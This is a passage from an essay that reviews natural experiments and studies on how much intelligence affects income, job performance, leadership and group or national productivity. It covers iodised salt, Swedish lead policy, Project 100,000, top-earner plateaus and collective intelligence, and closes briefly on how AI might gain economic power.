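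Feyrer, Politi and Weil (2017), in *The Cognitive Effects of Micronutrient Deficiency*, used military records from both world wars to estimate the effect of iodisation on intelligence. Doctors examining recruits in the First World War had recorded goitre, a swelling of the thyroid, which showed where iodine was scarce. The economists' data for the Second World War included each man's branch but not his test score. The army sent a larger share of its high scorers to the air forces, and men from low-iodine areas became more likely to serve there after iodisation. From this shift, the economists estimated a gain of about 15 IQ points for the most deficient quarter of the population.

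That is a very large gain to infer from job assignments, and the air forces may also have wanted healthier men. But it is broadly consistent with other evidence. Nico Bleichrodt and Marise Born (1994) combined studies from several countries and found a gap of 13.5 points between people with too little iodine and people with enough.

*When It Rains It Pours* (Adhvaryu, Bednar and colleagues, 2020) estimated that access to iodised salt during pregnancy raised the child's later income by 11 percent. It compared people whose mothers could buy iodised salt while pregnant with people born slightly earlier, and then compared that difference between states with high and low iodine deficiency. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the younger group earned 16 percent more than the older one in high-deficiency states and 5 percent more in low-deficiency states. The 5 percent would reflect whatever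 had changed for everyone, and the remaining 11 points would be the effect of iodine.

To estimate the value of an IQ point, we would have to divide the 11 percent gain in income by the gain in IQ among the same people whose incomes the economists compared, which neither team measured. Dividing by 15 points gives about 0.7 percent per point, but the 15-point gain applies only to the most deficient quarter of the population. The average gain across the whole population is a little under 4 points, which gives about 3 percent per point. The income gains were also largest among young women, some of whom took jobs they would not otherwise have had, whereas the IQ estimate comes entirely from men.

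Iodine may also violate the exclusion condition, because a shortage of thyroid hormone can stunt growth and leave people tired. Comparing people by date of birth removes some of this problem. People born just before 1924 also ate iodised salt from early childhood, so any benefit of eating it later in life should be similar for both groups. The remaining difference is the benefit of iodine before birth, much of which probably comes through the brain. Iodine therefore provides one of the better natural experiments for intelligence, although its effects on income and IQ can't yet be combined into one reliable ratio.

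### Lead in Swedish petrol

Lead damages the developing brain, and researchers have often described the harm in IQ points. Sweden offers an unusually good test of whether IQ is the right way to describe it, because the government cut the lead allowed in a litre of petrol by almost 80 percent between 1973 and 1981, and the air improved most in the neighbourhoods that had been most polluted.

*Early lead exposure and outcomes in adulthood* (Grönqvist, Nilsson and Robling, 2017) followed about 800,000 children born between 1972 and 1984. Few of them had had a blood test for lead, so the economists estimated their exposure from the lead in moss. Moss has no roots and absorbs metals only from the air and rain. A government agency had collected samples from about 1,000 places every five years, and the lead in each sample had built up over the previous three years. The economists compared children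 born in the same neighbourhood at different times, so lasting differences between rich and poor neighbourhoods did not affect the comparison.

Boys who grew up with less lead got better marks, were more likely to finish high school and had fewer criminal convictions. The effects on girls were smaller and less certain. Below a certain level of exposure, further reductions made little difference. For finishing high school, the economists put this level at roughly 3.5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood.

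The study then used the draft board's tests to examine how lead had affected the boys. Among men born before 1980, it found no consistent relationship between early exposure and intelligence test scores. Scores from the psychologist's interview did fall with exposure above the threshold, especially for perseverance and emotional stability. A later version, *Understanding How Low Levels of Early Lead Exposure Affect Children's Life Trajectories* (2020), concluded that such noncognitive skills explained a sizeable share of lead's effect on crime and education.

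The ratio is misleading in a case like this. The economists calculated that halving a boy's blood lead from 10 to 5 micrograms would raise his lifetime earnings by about 1.7 percent, just by making him more likely to finish high school. The ratio would be 3.4 percent per IQ point if the same reduction raised IQ by half a point, and 17 percent if it raised IQ by a tenth of a point. Both figures would mostly measure the value of perseverance and calm. The 1.7 percent is also a projection. The economists found little effect on actual earnings at ages 29 to 40, when some of the group had only recently left university.

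The Swedish evidence doesn't rule out that lead lowers intelligence. An earlier analysis of the same policy, *The Long-term Effects of Early Childhood Lead Exposure* (Nilsson, 2009), reported that lower exposure improved cognitive ability. Swedish children also had less lead in their blood than children in most other countries, even before the reforms. In Dunedin, New Zealand, where exposure was higher and rich and poor children had similar levels, Aaron Reuben and colleagues (2017) found that each extra 5 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood in childhood was associated with an IQ about 1.6 points lower at age 38. The lost IQ accounted for part of the lower occupational status of the most exposed people. *What are the effects of early childhood exposure to environmental lead*, which is mainly about adult personality, cites a study of 849 children that found small negative effects on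 IQ.

Some other studies can't separate harm to thinking from harm to personality, because they measure thinking with school marks or reading tests, which Grönqvist and colleagues point out also depend on personality. A restless child may read badly without being any worse at reasoning.

Studies of treatment for exposed children have the same problem. *Life after Lead* (Billings and Schnepel, 2018) compares two groups of similar children in Charlotte, North Carolina: those whose blood tests made them eligible for help, and those whose results fell short of the cut-off. The help largely reversed the harm usually associated with lead. But it could include removing lead from the home, medical checks, advice on nutrition and referrals to public assistance, so we can't use the results to work out the value of any one of these, or of an IQ point.

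### Longer schooling

Reforms that keep children in school longer raise test scores more reliably. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, combined 42 data sets with more than 600,000 people. They separated three ways of estimating the gain from a year of school:

| Comparison | Gain per year of school |
|---|---|
| People with different amounts of schooling, adjusted for an earlier test | 1.2 IQ points |
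| People before and after a reform that lengthened schooling | 2.1 IQ points |
| Children of nearly the same age on either side of the cut-off for starting school | 5.2 IQ points |

The reforms provide the most useful figure here, because they affected nearly everyone of a given age and researchers could test many of those people as adults. If an extra compulsory year raised intelligence by 2 points and earnings by 8 percent, simple division would make each point worth 4 percent. That estimate isn't credible, because school also teaches people trades and gives them certificates that employers ask for. Much of the 8 percent could therefore arise without any change in intelligence.

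It is also doubtful whether the 2 points are a gain in *g*. A rise in *g* should raise scores on every mental test, and raise them most on the tests that correlate most strongly with *g*. If *g* rises by 0.2 standard deviations, scores should rise by 0.16 standard deviations on a test that correlates with *g* at 0.8, and by 0.08 on one that correlates at 0.4. If vocabulary scores rise a lot and reasoning scores hardly change, pupils have probably just learned more words.

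Magnus Carlsson and colleagues (2015) found something close to that second pattern in Sweden. The draft board tested men on more or less arbitrary dates, so some had spent more days in class than others of the same age. Ten extra school days raised scores on tests of vocabulary and technical knowledge by about 1 percent of a standard deviation, which would come to nearly 3 IQ points over a school year. Scores on the logic and spatial tests didn't rise. Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary (2015) reached a similar conclusion from about 1,100 Scots who took an intelligence test at 11 and a set of mental tests at about 70. The results best fitted the idea that schooling had improved particular skills directly, without raising *g*.

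Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, however, found gains in all the broad kinds of ability they examined, including reasoning. Schools may produce these gains by teaching many separate skills rather than by raising *g*. For some purposes that would be just as good, since an accountant who has learned to handle fractions can use them whichever factor improved. But those skills may help much less with unfamiliar problems, where people who worry about superhuman machines expect intelligence to matter most.

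### Lowering the bar for recruits

Recruitment is a different kind of natural experiment because when an employer lowers its standards, nobody's intelligence changes. Researchers therefore can't divide a change in outcomes by a gain in IQ, but they can see how people perform in jobs that would normally have been closed to them. This deals with range restriction, the problem that has kept the dispute over hiring tests going, but not with confounding.

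The largest case is Project 100,000. Between October 1966 and December 1971, the US military admitted 341,127 men who fell short of its previous standards, nine-tenths of them because of their test scores. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, believed that the tests underestimated poor men and that military training could lift them out of poverty. *Reassessing Project 100,000* (Warne, 2026) re-examines the technical reports that military researchers wrote at the time. The men's median IQ was 83, and their median reading level was that of an American sixth-grader (about age 12). In the table below, the first three rows come from Defense Department records, and the last comes from a Navy experiment in training aircraft mechanics.

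| Outcome | Project 100,000 men | Other recruits |
|---|---|---|
| Passed basic training | 94.6 percent | 97.5 percent |
| Repeated part of basic training | 5.9 percent | 1.7 percent |
| Passed training for their assigned job | 90 percent | 96 percent |
| Failed the training to repair airframes | 20 percent (6 of 30 men) | 1.2 percent |

The first and third rows may understate how much intelligence matters to a soldier, because the services usually put these men in low-skill jobs, and over a third of those in the army went into combat roles. The Navy experiment suggests how such men might do in a more demanding job. Instructors gave 30 men with IQs between 85 and 90 extra help and time, but more than 85 percent still had to repeat each of the last two courses. On some measures of job knowledge, they scored over two standard deviations below ordinary trainees, whose average IQ was about 110.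 They came much closer on practical tasks such as metalworking, where the difference was not statistically significant.

After seven months of maintenance work, supervisors rated the Project 100,000 men 0.8 of a standard deviation below the others. The two groups differed by about 22 IQ points, so the gap was roughly 0.54 of a standard deviation for every 15 points. Sackett's group estimated a validity of 0.31 for hiring tests, which would predict a gap of 0.31 of a standard deviation for every 15 points. But with so few men, the uncertainty around the 0.8 runs from about zero to 1.6, which easily includes the smaller prediction. The low scorers also differed in other ways. Across Project 100,000 as a whole, 45 percent had been unemployed when they joined, and fewer than half had finished high school. Some of their difficulty may have come from poor schooling, as McNamara believed, although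 literacy classes lasting weeks or months brought few long-term benefits.

A few years later, the military admitted many low scorers by accident. In January 1976 it adopted a new test, the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery, with a faulty table for converting raw scores into percentiles. Recruits at the low end received scores 15 to 17 percentile points too high, according to *Solving a Marine Corps Recruiting Mystery* by CNA, a research organisation that advises the US Navy and Marine Corps. A man scored at the 31st percentile, equivalent to an IQ of about 93, might really have been at the 15th, equivalent to about 84. By 1979, nearly half of the army's recruits belonged in the second-lowest of its five score categories. The military didn't correct the error until 1980.

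The mistake produced some evidence that a planned experiment might have missed. The latest Marines had the highest official scores ever, but drill instructors complained that they were slow. The complaints reached General Robert Barrow, and William Sims, a CNA analyst, traced the mismatch to the test. Supervisors who know a recruit's score may see what they expect, but these instructors had every reason to expect clever recruits, so that bias is unlikely to explain their complaints.

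Boyer (1981) explains in *Performance of Navy Service Members Erroneously Enlisted* that the same test determined which military occupations a recruit could enter. The inflated scores could therefore put men into jobs that their true scores would have ruled out, whereas the services had deliberately kept most Project 100,000 men out of such jobs, so the accident is the better guide to how low scorers perform when nobody makes allowances for them. It still can't separate the effects of low intelligence from those of the poor schooling or family troubles that may have accompanied it.

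Laurence and Ramsberger, who wrote a book on both episodes, found that after leaving the military, many of the men were worse off, economically and socially, than comparable men who had never served. This counts against McNamara's hope that service would lead to civilian success. But the finding concerns the value of military service to men with low scores, not what they would have earned with higher ones.

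Civilian employers have unintentionally run similar experiments. *Intelligence matters more than you think for career success*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, retells two cases from Schmidt and Hunter. In 1978 a US Steel plant in Pennsylvania stopped giving apprenticeships to the top scorers on an intelligence test and began choosing by seniority among everyone who met a minimum score, which most people could reach. The new apprentices learned less, took longer and dropped out more often. In the 1980s the Washington police stopped selecting recruits by intelligence. Eighty percent of new hires then couldn't complete the training until the department made it easier, and the share of murders the police solved fell from among the highest in the country to among the lowest.

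The apprentices' results are fairly convincing, although choosing by seniority also favours older workers, who may learn a new trade more slowly than equally intelligent younger ones. The murder figures are much weaker evidence. Murders in Washington more than tripled between 1985 and 1991, during the crack epidemic, and detectives with three times as many cases would have solved a smaller share of them whoever the department had hired.

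### Why the evidence comes from the low end

Most of these events concern people who had lost some of their potential or whom employers would normally have rejected. Iodised salt improves a child's intelligence only if the mother was short of iodine. Removing lead can at best prevent the harm it would have done, and in Sweden that benefit shrank at low exposures. Reforms to the school-leaving age mainly affect pupils who would have left as soon as they could. The steel apprentices are a partial exception, since the plant had previously chosen the highest scorers, but even there the change was a loss.

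Natural experiments provide little evidence about the value of raising above-average intelligence, partly because accidents rarely improve a healthy brain. Whole populations have been exposed to poison, hunger and clerical errors, but never to a food additive that made bright children brilliant. We can't assume that a value of 2 percent per IQ point, estimated from children who escaped a deficiency, also applies to an increase from 130 to 145.

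## Evidence about the most intelligent and the most powerful

It is largely true that the world's richest people and heads of government are rarely its best mathematicians, and that many people with very high IQs have ordinary jobs. People who doubt the value of intelligence often cite this, arguing that the cleverest people would be in charge if intelligence were so useful. However, we should expect to see the same pattern even if intelligence helps a great deal.

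### The arithmetic of extremes

Suppose that intelligence and success both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and correlate at 0.40. Success could mean income or power, as long as we can rank people by it. If we measure both in standard deviations from the average, then:

*expected intelligence = 0.40 × success*

The most successful 1 percent of people are on average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean in success. Their expected intelligence is therefore 1.07 standard deviations above the mean, or an IQ of 116. About one person in seven scores higher. The most successful one in a million are on average 4.95 standard deviations above the mean in success, so their average IQ is about 130. In a country of 300 million, nearly 7 million people would score higher than the average of the 300 most successful.

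We can also start from a person's IQ. Someone with an IQ of 145 is three standard deviations above the mean, so their expected success is 0.40 × 3, or 1.2, standard deviations above the mean. Individuals vary around their expected success with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.40²), or about 0.92. The top 1 percent starts at 2.33, so this person has to exceed their expected success by 1.13, and about 11 percent of people with that IQ do. Someone with an average IQ has to exceed theirs by 2.33, and only about 0.6 percent do.

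| IQ | Chance of reaching the top 1 percent | Chance of reaching the top one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6 percent | 1 in 9 million |
| 115 | 1.8 percent | 1 in a million |
| 130 | 4.8 percent | 1 in 125,000 |
| 145 | 11 percent | 1 in 19,000 |

High intelligence can greatly improve a person's chances of joining the elite even though millions of people are cleverer than its typical member, so sceptics and believers in the value of intelligence can both cite true facts. In this example, a person with an IQ of 145 is about 20 times as likely as an average person to reach the top 1 percent, and about 500 times as likely to reach the top one in a million. But people with an IQ of 145 or more are so rare that they make up fewer than 2 percent of the top 1 percent. About one in eight members of the top 1 percent have a below-average IQ.

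These figures would be the same whatever caused the correlation, even if intelligence had no effect and rich families produced both the high scores and the success.

### Small selection pools

George had another explanation for why the powerful are not the most intelligent. He imagined a king who chooses the bravest and smartest of his ten sons as his heir, even though more than a million of his 100 million subjects are braver and smarter. Belonging to a very small group of candidates may matter more than intelligence for gaining power, but someone who sees intelligent people in power may conclude that intelligence is the key.

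Intelligence affects only ten people's chances of taking the throne in this kingdom. Ten more IQ points could win it for a prince but wouldn't help a farmer. How far the example applies to a modern economy depends on how small the groups of candidates are and whether intelligence helps people get into them, for instance by winning them a place at a selective university.

Swedish companies provide some evidence, because some choose their chief executive from one family and others from the whole labour market. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, matched the draft board's tests of 1.3 million men to records of who later ran a company. The median chief executive of a firm with assets of at least $1.3 billion had scored in the top 17 percent for intelligence, or an IQ of about 114. Chief executives of family firms did worse on the traits the study measured (intelligence,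 personality and height), especially members of the founding family who had not founded the firm themselves. This is what George would predict, although heirs may make up for lower scores with connections and early experience of the business.

A score of 114 is also roughly what we would expect from the median large-firm chief executive's income, which was in the top 0.1 percent, if intelligence and income correlated at about 0.3. There are also far more able people than top jobs. For every large-firm chief executive, more than 100 other men in management had a better combination of the three traits than the median one but didn't become one during the seven years of the study. Some may not have wanted the job. According to Science Norway, the researchers suspect that many of the smartest people think the pay doesn't make up for the pressure and uncertainty.

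Patel argues that political power comes mostly from authority and trust, but this doesn't explain who gets them. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) studied Sweden's municipal politicians and national legislators. An earlier version of the paper reported that the municipal politicians were, on average, significantly smarter and better leaders than the general population. The difference remained after controlling for family background, and politicians came from rich and poor families in remarkably even proportions. So Swedish politics is not much like George's kingdom. Other countries may be less open, and most of these politicians sat on local councils rather than running a government.

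### Studying only successful people

Researchers can get the wrong answer if they look only at people who have already succeeded. Suppose a town has 400 adults. Half are clever and half are well connected, and the two traits are unrelated, so there are 100 people with each combination. Anyone with at least one trait joins the town's elite, which therefore has 300 members. All 100 members without connections are clever, since they could not have got in otherwise, but only half of the 200 with connections are. If connections also win people the best jobs within the elite, the people in those jobs will be less clever on average than the other members. A researcher who studied only the elite might conclude that intelligence holds people back, even though a third of the members got in only because they were clever.

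Correlations also shrink when everyone in a sample is similarly successful, much as they do when a firm's employees all have similar test scores. In the example with a correlation of 0.40, the correlation among the most successful 1 percent is about 0.13.

Some of George's commenters also looked only at successful people when they cited Bill Gates and Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, as evidence that intelligence leads to wealth and power. To judge how much intelligence helped, we would need to know how many equally clever people became neither rich nor powerful.

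### Whether the benefits level off

Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021), in *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, found no harm from high ability and no threshold above which intelligence stops helping, though many people believe there is one, perhaps at an IQ of 100 or 120. They used data on 48,558 people from four long-running American and British studies. Higher ability in youth was associated with better results on most of the occupational, educational, health and social outcomes they examined. Allowing the relationship to curve, instead of fitting a straight line, explained only another 0.1 percent of the variance on average.

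That figure is less decisive than it sounds, because few people are far above average. If intelligence and an outcome correlated at 0.40 but the benefit stopped at an IQ of 120, allowing for this would explain about 0.4 percent more of the variance, or less than 0.1 percent more if the benefit stopped at 130. The study is therefore good evidence against a threshold at 100 or 120, but weaker evidence against one at 130 or above.

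We would expect only about 1,100 of the 48,558 people to have an IQ above 130, and about 65 to have one above 145. Some of the tests also have a ceiling, meaning that everyone above a certain ability gets the same top score. One of the four studies followed Wisconsin high school students who had taken a 30-minute test of 90 questions. *Sources of Inequality at Birth* (2026) reports that their IQ scores ranged from 61 to 145, so we can't use those scores to find out whether an IQ of 160 is more useful than one of 145.

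*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the draft board test scores of 59,000 Swedish men who earned different wages. Average scores rose strongly with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them, although they earned twice as much as the next 2 percent (Linköping University, 2023).

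Such a plateau could appear even if more intelligence always raised a person's expected wage. Denrell and Liu published models of this in 2012, and Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains them. In one model, each success makes the next more likely, as when a lucky first job leads to a better second one. Lucky people of moderate ability can then outnumber extremely able people at the top, because moderate ability is much more common.

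Suppose that surgeons have an average IQ of 125 and earn 200,000 a year, with the cleverest earning a little more. Company founders have an average IQ of 115, and one in a thousand makes 10 million a year by pure luck. The richest people in this economy will have an average IQ of 115, lower than the surgeons' average, even though a surgeon would still earn more by being cleverer. The Swedish researchers also think that luck probably plays a major role in who gets the highest wages, along with social background (quoted in University of Amsterdam, 2023).

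### The replies from Finland and Norway

The plateau may appear only in the Swedish data. A post about the study on the blog Wash Park Prophet (2023) points out that the top 1 percent of the sample was only about 590 men. Keuschnigg's group started with 670,203 men who entered the labour market between 1991 and 2003, but kept only the 59,387 who had a suitable test score and 11 years of wage data centred on age 40.

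Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, looked for the same plateau in Finnish records, which had more than 3,000 tested men in each percentile of earnings. Below the top tenth of earners, the Finnish and Swedish graphs were very similar. But in Finland, average scores kept rising with earnings, and rose fastest at the top. The average man at the 80th percentile of earnings was at about the 60th percentile of test scores, compared with the 68th for men at the 90th percentile of earnings and the 80th for men in the top 1 percent. When Terviö instead compared the earnings of men with different scores, earnings also rose fastest among the highest scorers.

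Terviö, Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg then compared more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway. They found a very similar pattern in both countries, according to their summary, which Marginal Revolution reprints in *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024). Men in the top 1 percent of earners scored about one standard deviation higher than median earners. Some high scorers earned very little, but hardly any top earners had very low scores.

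Terviö could not explain why Sweden was different. One suggestion he made was that business owners may take their income as dividends or capital gains, which wage records leave out. In *The Ability Gradient in Tax Responsiveness*, Bastani and Waldenström (2022) found that Swedes in the top tenth of ability responded twice as strongly as the average person to a jump in the tax rate, partly because able business owners shifted income. Such shifting could remove some clever people from the top of the wage distribution, though the study was not about the plateau. But leaving out income from entrepreneurship made little difference to the Finnish results.

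The Finnish data have a weakness too. Statistical agencies often mask very high incomes, and these records replace every wage in the top 1 percent with that group's median. Terviö therefore couldn't tell whether the highest-paid men in the group scored higher than those who had barely made it in.

Böhm and colleagues found in *Since You're So Rich, You Must Be Really Smart* that pay in Swedish finance rose greatly relative to pay in other industries, while the measured talent of the people working there did not improve, even at the top. A rise like that moves people up the income ranking for reasons unrelated to their intelligence.

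### Leaders who seem too clever

Even if more intelligence always improved a leader's decisions, it could reduce support for the leader, because people may find it hard to follow someone much cleverer than they are.

Suppose people think most highly of a leader whose IQ is 18 points above the group's average. The best IQ for a leader would then depend on the group. It would be 118 in an office where the average is 100, and 148 in a laboratory where the average is 130. A researcher who studied only the office might mistake 118 for the point at which intelligence stops helping leaders in general.

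People's opinions of leaders also differ from what leaders achieve, although leaders who can't win people over may find it hard to get things done. Adams and colleagues found that Swedish chief executives' pay and the size of their firms both rose steadily with intelligence, with no point at which more intelligence went with less of either. Neither correlation was strong.

### Testing children beyond the usual ceiling

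Researchers can avoid a test ceiling by giving children a test for older people. Pupils who all get full marks on an ordinary school test can get very different scores on an exam meant for 17-year-olds. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in the United States in 1971, used the SAT this way to identify exceptionally able 12- and 13-year-olds and has followed them into adulthood.

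Lubinski's *Education, intelligence, placement, and selection* compares children who performed at two different levels at age 12. Those who scored as well as the average college-bound school-leaver later earned doctorates at about 10 times the usual rate. Those who matched the top 5 percent of school-leavers did so at about 20 times the usual rate, and also had more patents and publications and higher incomes. Within the top 1 percent of ability, higher scorers were more likely to produce creative work, even among people with the same level of degree from similarly prestigious universities.

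*On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014) describes the same pattern for tenure at a research university and for patents. Terviö cites a Finnish result that doesn't depend on seeking out gifted children. About 7 percent of the men with the highest score on the military's visual reasoning test became inventors, compared with less than 1 percent of those below the median.

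This is the best evidence that intelligence continues to matter far above the average, at least in technical work. But it doesn't remove confounding. Parents who enter a 12-year-old for a college admissions test may help in many other ways, and a very high score can lead to special courses and attention. Universities also select doctoral students partly by similar tests, so a high score may help someone get into a doctoral program as well as reflect an ability to do the work. Patents and doctorates also don't measure political power or great wealth.

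Measuring the outcomes can be as hard as measuring intelligence. In the 1920s, Hollingworth and Cobb followed two groups of eight-year-olds, one with IQs of about 145 and the other about 165. Lubinski reports that the group with higher IQs had learned noticeably more by age 11, but that the tests of knowledge were too easy to show how much more.

### The very richest

Harder tests can't solve the shortage of people at the very top. In a country of ten million, the most successful one in a million are ten people. Even if all ten took an excellent intelligence test, chance alone could put their average score about 9 points above or below the expected value. A correlation of 0.40 between intelligence and success predicts an average IQ of 130 for such people, while a correlation of 0.34 predicts 125. To have an 80 percent chance of telling these apart, a researcher would need about 60 such people,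 which would require a population of 60 million.

Inheritance also complicates the evidence from wealth. Suppose half the people on a list of billionaires inherited their money and have an average IQ of 105, while the other half built companies and have an average of 125. The average for the whole list is 115, which describes neither group. To find out how much intelligence helps people build a fortune, a researcher would have to leave out the heirs and compare the founders with everyone who tried to build a company and failed.

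## Gains to one person and gains to a whole group

Comparing founders who succeeded with founders who failed could show how much intelligence helps one founder against the rest. It couldn't show what would happen if all of them became more intelligent, because many of them compete for the same customers. Estimates of how intelligence affects individual earnings have the same limitation. They compare people within one society, and if everyone in it became more able, the society could gain more or less than the individual gains suggest.

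### Positional gains and spillovers

Suppose ten people apply for a job that pays 60,000 a year, and the nine who don't get it take jobs that pay 40,000. The employer hires whoever scores highest on a test. If one applicant gains ten IQ points and wins the job as a result, she earns 20,000 more, but the person she beat earns 20,000 less. Her gain is positional, meaning it depends on her rank, so if all ten applicants gain ten points, they finish in the same order and nobody's pay changes.

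Most jobs aren't purely positional, meaning that who holds them affects how much society gains. Suppose a woman's intelligence gets her a job that pays 20,000 a year more than she would otherwise earn. If her work is worth 5,000 a year more than the runner-up's would have been, society gains 5,000 a year, but a study of individual earnings would still attribute a gain of 20,000 to her intelligence.

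Individual earnings can also understate the value of intelligence. Suppose ten workers each carry out one step in making a product, and a mistake at any step ruins it. Each worker gets her step right 95 percent of the time, so about 60 percent of the products are good (0.95 to the tenth power). They share the revenue equally. If one worker becomes more able and gets her step right 99 percent of the time, output rises by about 4 percent, and so does everyone's pay. Most of the benefit of each worker's ability is therefore a spillover, an effect on other people's results. Because she still earns the same as her colleagues, a researcher who compared the ten workers would conclude that ability has no effect on pay. Yet if all ten improved as much as she did, 90 percent of the products would be good and everyone would earn 51 percent more.

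The economist Michael Kremer proposed a theory of this kind of production in 1993. He named it after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*.

Negotiation can be positional or not, depending on what people are negotiating about. In *Hive Mind*, the economist Garett Jones describes two experiments at Vanderbilt University with students who had taken a business school admissions test. In the first, one student sold tin to another, and they negotiated only the price. Higher scorers did no better than lower scorers. In the second, a developer and a department store negotiated a contract for space in a shopping mall, with many details that could make the deal more valuable to both. Pairs with higher average scores created more total value.

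### Choosing whom people play with

Researchers can't give people ten extra IQ points, but they can choose whom people work with. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos (2019) gave participants a reasoning test, sorted them into higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups, and had the members of each group play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with one another for money.

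In this game, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose, using invented numbers, that both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, a player always scores more by defecting. But in the main experiment, each round had a 75 percent chance of being followed by another with the same partner, so a pair played four rounds on average. Against a partner who cooperates until the other player defects and then always defects, a player who keeps cooperating would average 12 points, while one who defects from the start would average only 7.

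An early version of the paper reported that the two kinds of group cooperated at similar rates at first, but cooperation then rose to almost 100 percent in the higher-scoring groups and declined in the lower-scoring ones. The economists traced the divergence to small but persistent differences in how players responded when a partner had cooperated. They think lower scorers more often failed to weigh an immediate gain against a later loss. The two kinds of group behaved alike when another round was less likely, which made cooperation less profitable. This similarity suggests that the higher scorers weren't simply nicer.

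People who score differently on a reasoning test may also differ in other ways, although the groups were otherwise very similar. A follow-up by the same three economists, *Intelligence, Errors, and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2022), largely avoids this problem by comparing groups separated by score with mixed groups. Lower scorers in mixed groups earned more than those in separate groups, though they were no more able, so the extra money came from being grouped with higher scorers. Higher scorers earned less in mixed groups, but average earnings were higher overall.

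Mixing workers of different ability doesn't always raise total output. Jones (2011), in *National IQ and National Productivity*, illustrates Kremer's theory with four workers, two of whom never make a mistake and two of whom succeed half the time. Each product needs two workers, and both must succeed. If the two best workers are paired, the two pairs produce an average of 1 and 0.25, for a total of 1.25. If each of them is paired with a weaker worker, both pairs produce an average of 0.5, for a total of 1. So even when one person's ability clearly makes others more productive, its total value depends on the kind of work and on who works with whom.

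Other experiments link ability to cooperation. Jones collected dozens of prisoner's dilemma studies from American universities and found that students cooperated 5 to 8 percent more for each 100 points on their university's average SAT score. This is weaker evidence than the sorting experiments, because students at selective universities also differ from other students in wealth and many other ways. In unpublished experiments, Jones and two colleagues found that a pair's IQ mattered five times as much for cooperation as one player's own IQ.

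Cooperation in these games benefits everyone in the game, but outside the laboratory it can harm other people. Two firms that secretly agree to keep prices high are also cooperating in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and their customers pay higher prices as a result.

### Whether clever people make clever groups

In *Evidence from a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley and her colleagues randomly assigned 699 people to 192 groups and tested the groups on a wider range of tasks: puzzles, brainstorming, moral decisions and negotiations. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. A single factor, which the researchers called *c*, accounted for about 43 percent of the differences in groups' performance, much as *g* does for individuals.

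But *c* correlated only weakly with the members' average intelligence. Groups scored higher on *c* if their members took more equal turns speaking, were better at judging emotions from photographs of eyes, and included more women. If these findings are right, making everyone more intelligent might do little for teamwork.

Woolley's team has repeated the result several times. In *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?*, the factor accounted for 49 percent of the differences among groups that met face to face and 41 percent among groups that communicated only by text. But Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, reviewed 19 samples and found that while every attempt by Woolley's team had reproduced the factor, every independent attempt had failed partly or completely.

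The independent studies also contradict one another. *Collective intelligence is not necessarily present in virtual groups* reports that groups using a text-based tool showed no general factor, and that groups of more intelligent people did no better than others. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta found a general factor, but concluded that it was mostly the members' own intelligence. *High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024) reports that two factors fitted the results of 29 student groups better than one, and that none of Woolley's three predictors had a significant effect.

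| Research | What was compared with members' intelligence | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Three older meta-analyses | Group performance | 0.28 |
| Woolley's second study | *c* | 0.15 |
| Bates and Gupta | Group test scores | About 0.9 |
| Rowe and colleagues (2021), five samples | Performance on a separate task | 0.06 |
| Rowe and colleagues (2024), 29 groups | Group test scores | 0.24 |
| Rowe and colleagues (2024), 30 students | Marks for group assignments | 0.40 |

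Small samples explain some of this variation. Rowe and colleagues calculated that about 80 percent of the studies they reviewed had too few groups to detect the main correlations reliably. The choice of tasks probably matters too. Several of Woolley's tasks, such as planning a shopping trip together, don't resemble an intelligence test. In the 2024 study, members' average intelligence correlated at 0.69 with the group's score on a reasoning test, but at only 0.24 with its score on all the tasks combined.

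In *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2025) tested 105 pairs of students on problems with definite answers. Pairs got 80 percent of reasoning questions right, compared with 69 percent for the same students working alone. The researchers attribute a pair's collective intelligence mostly to cognitive ability and confidence, with a small contribution from social sensitivity.

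These correlations also understate what would happen if everybody became more able. When researchers form groups at random, clever and less clever members partly cancel out, so average IQ varies less between groups than IQ does between individuals, which is another case of range restriction. For groups of three, the averages have a standard deviation of 15/√3, or 8.7 points. With a correlation of 0.28, a group whose average IQ is 8.7 points higher would be expected to perform 0.28 standard deviations better. Raising every member's IQ by 15 points would then improve group performance by about 0.48 standard deviations, if the effect is causal and linear.

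### Richer nations and higher scores

A laboratory group lasts a few hours and can't pass a law or build a power station, so economists have had to compare whole countries to study spillovers through institutions. Jones reports that 15 more IQ points are associated with about 15 percent higher wages within a country but 150 percent higher productivity between countries. Quartz's *having smart neighbors could mean a higher income for you* reports 1 percent more income per IQ point within a country and 6 percent more between countries.

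Jones calls this contrast the paradox of IQ and thinks that spillovers explain it. More intelligent people tend to be more patient, so a nation of them should save more and have more machinery to work with. They cooperate more readily, which should make their government more honest. They can run production processes that a single mistake would ruin. They are also more likely to support free markets and trade, which Jones believes make countries richer.

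Patel uses Jones's argument to predict how AI might become powerful. He expects this to happen through automated firms outcompeting other firms in ordinary commercial ways, rather than through one AI outthinking everyone. One of his readers replied that a single AI is already a collective, because it can copy itself and share what it has learned.

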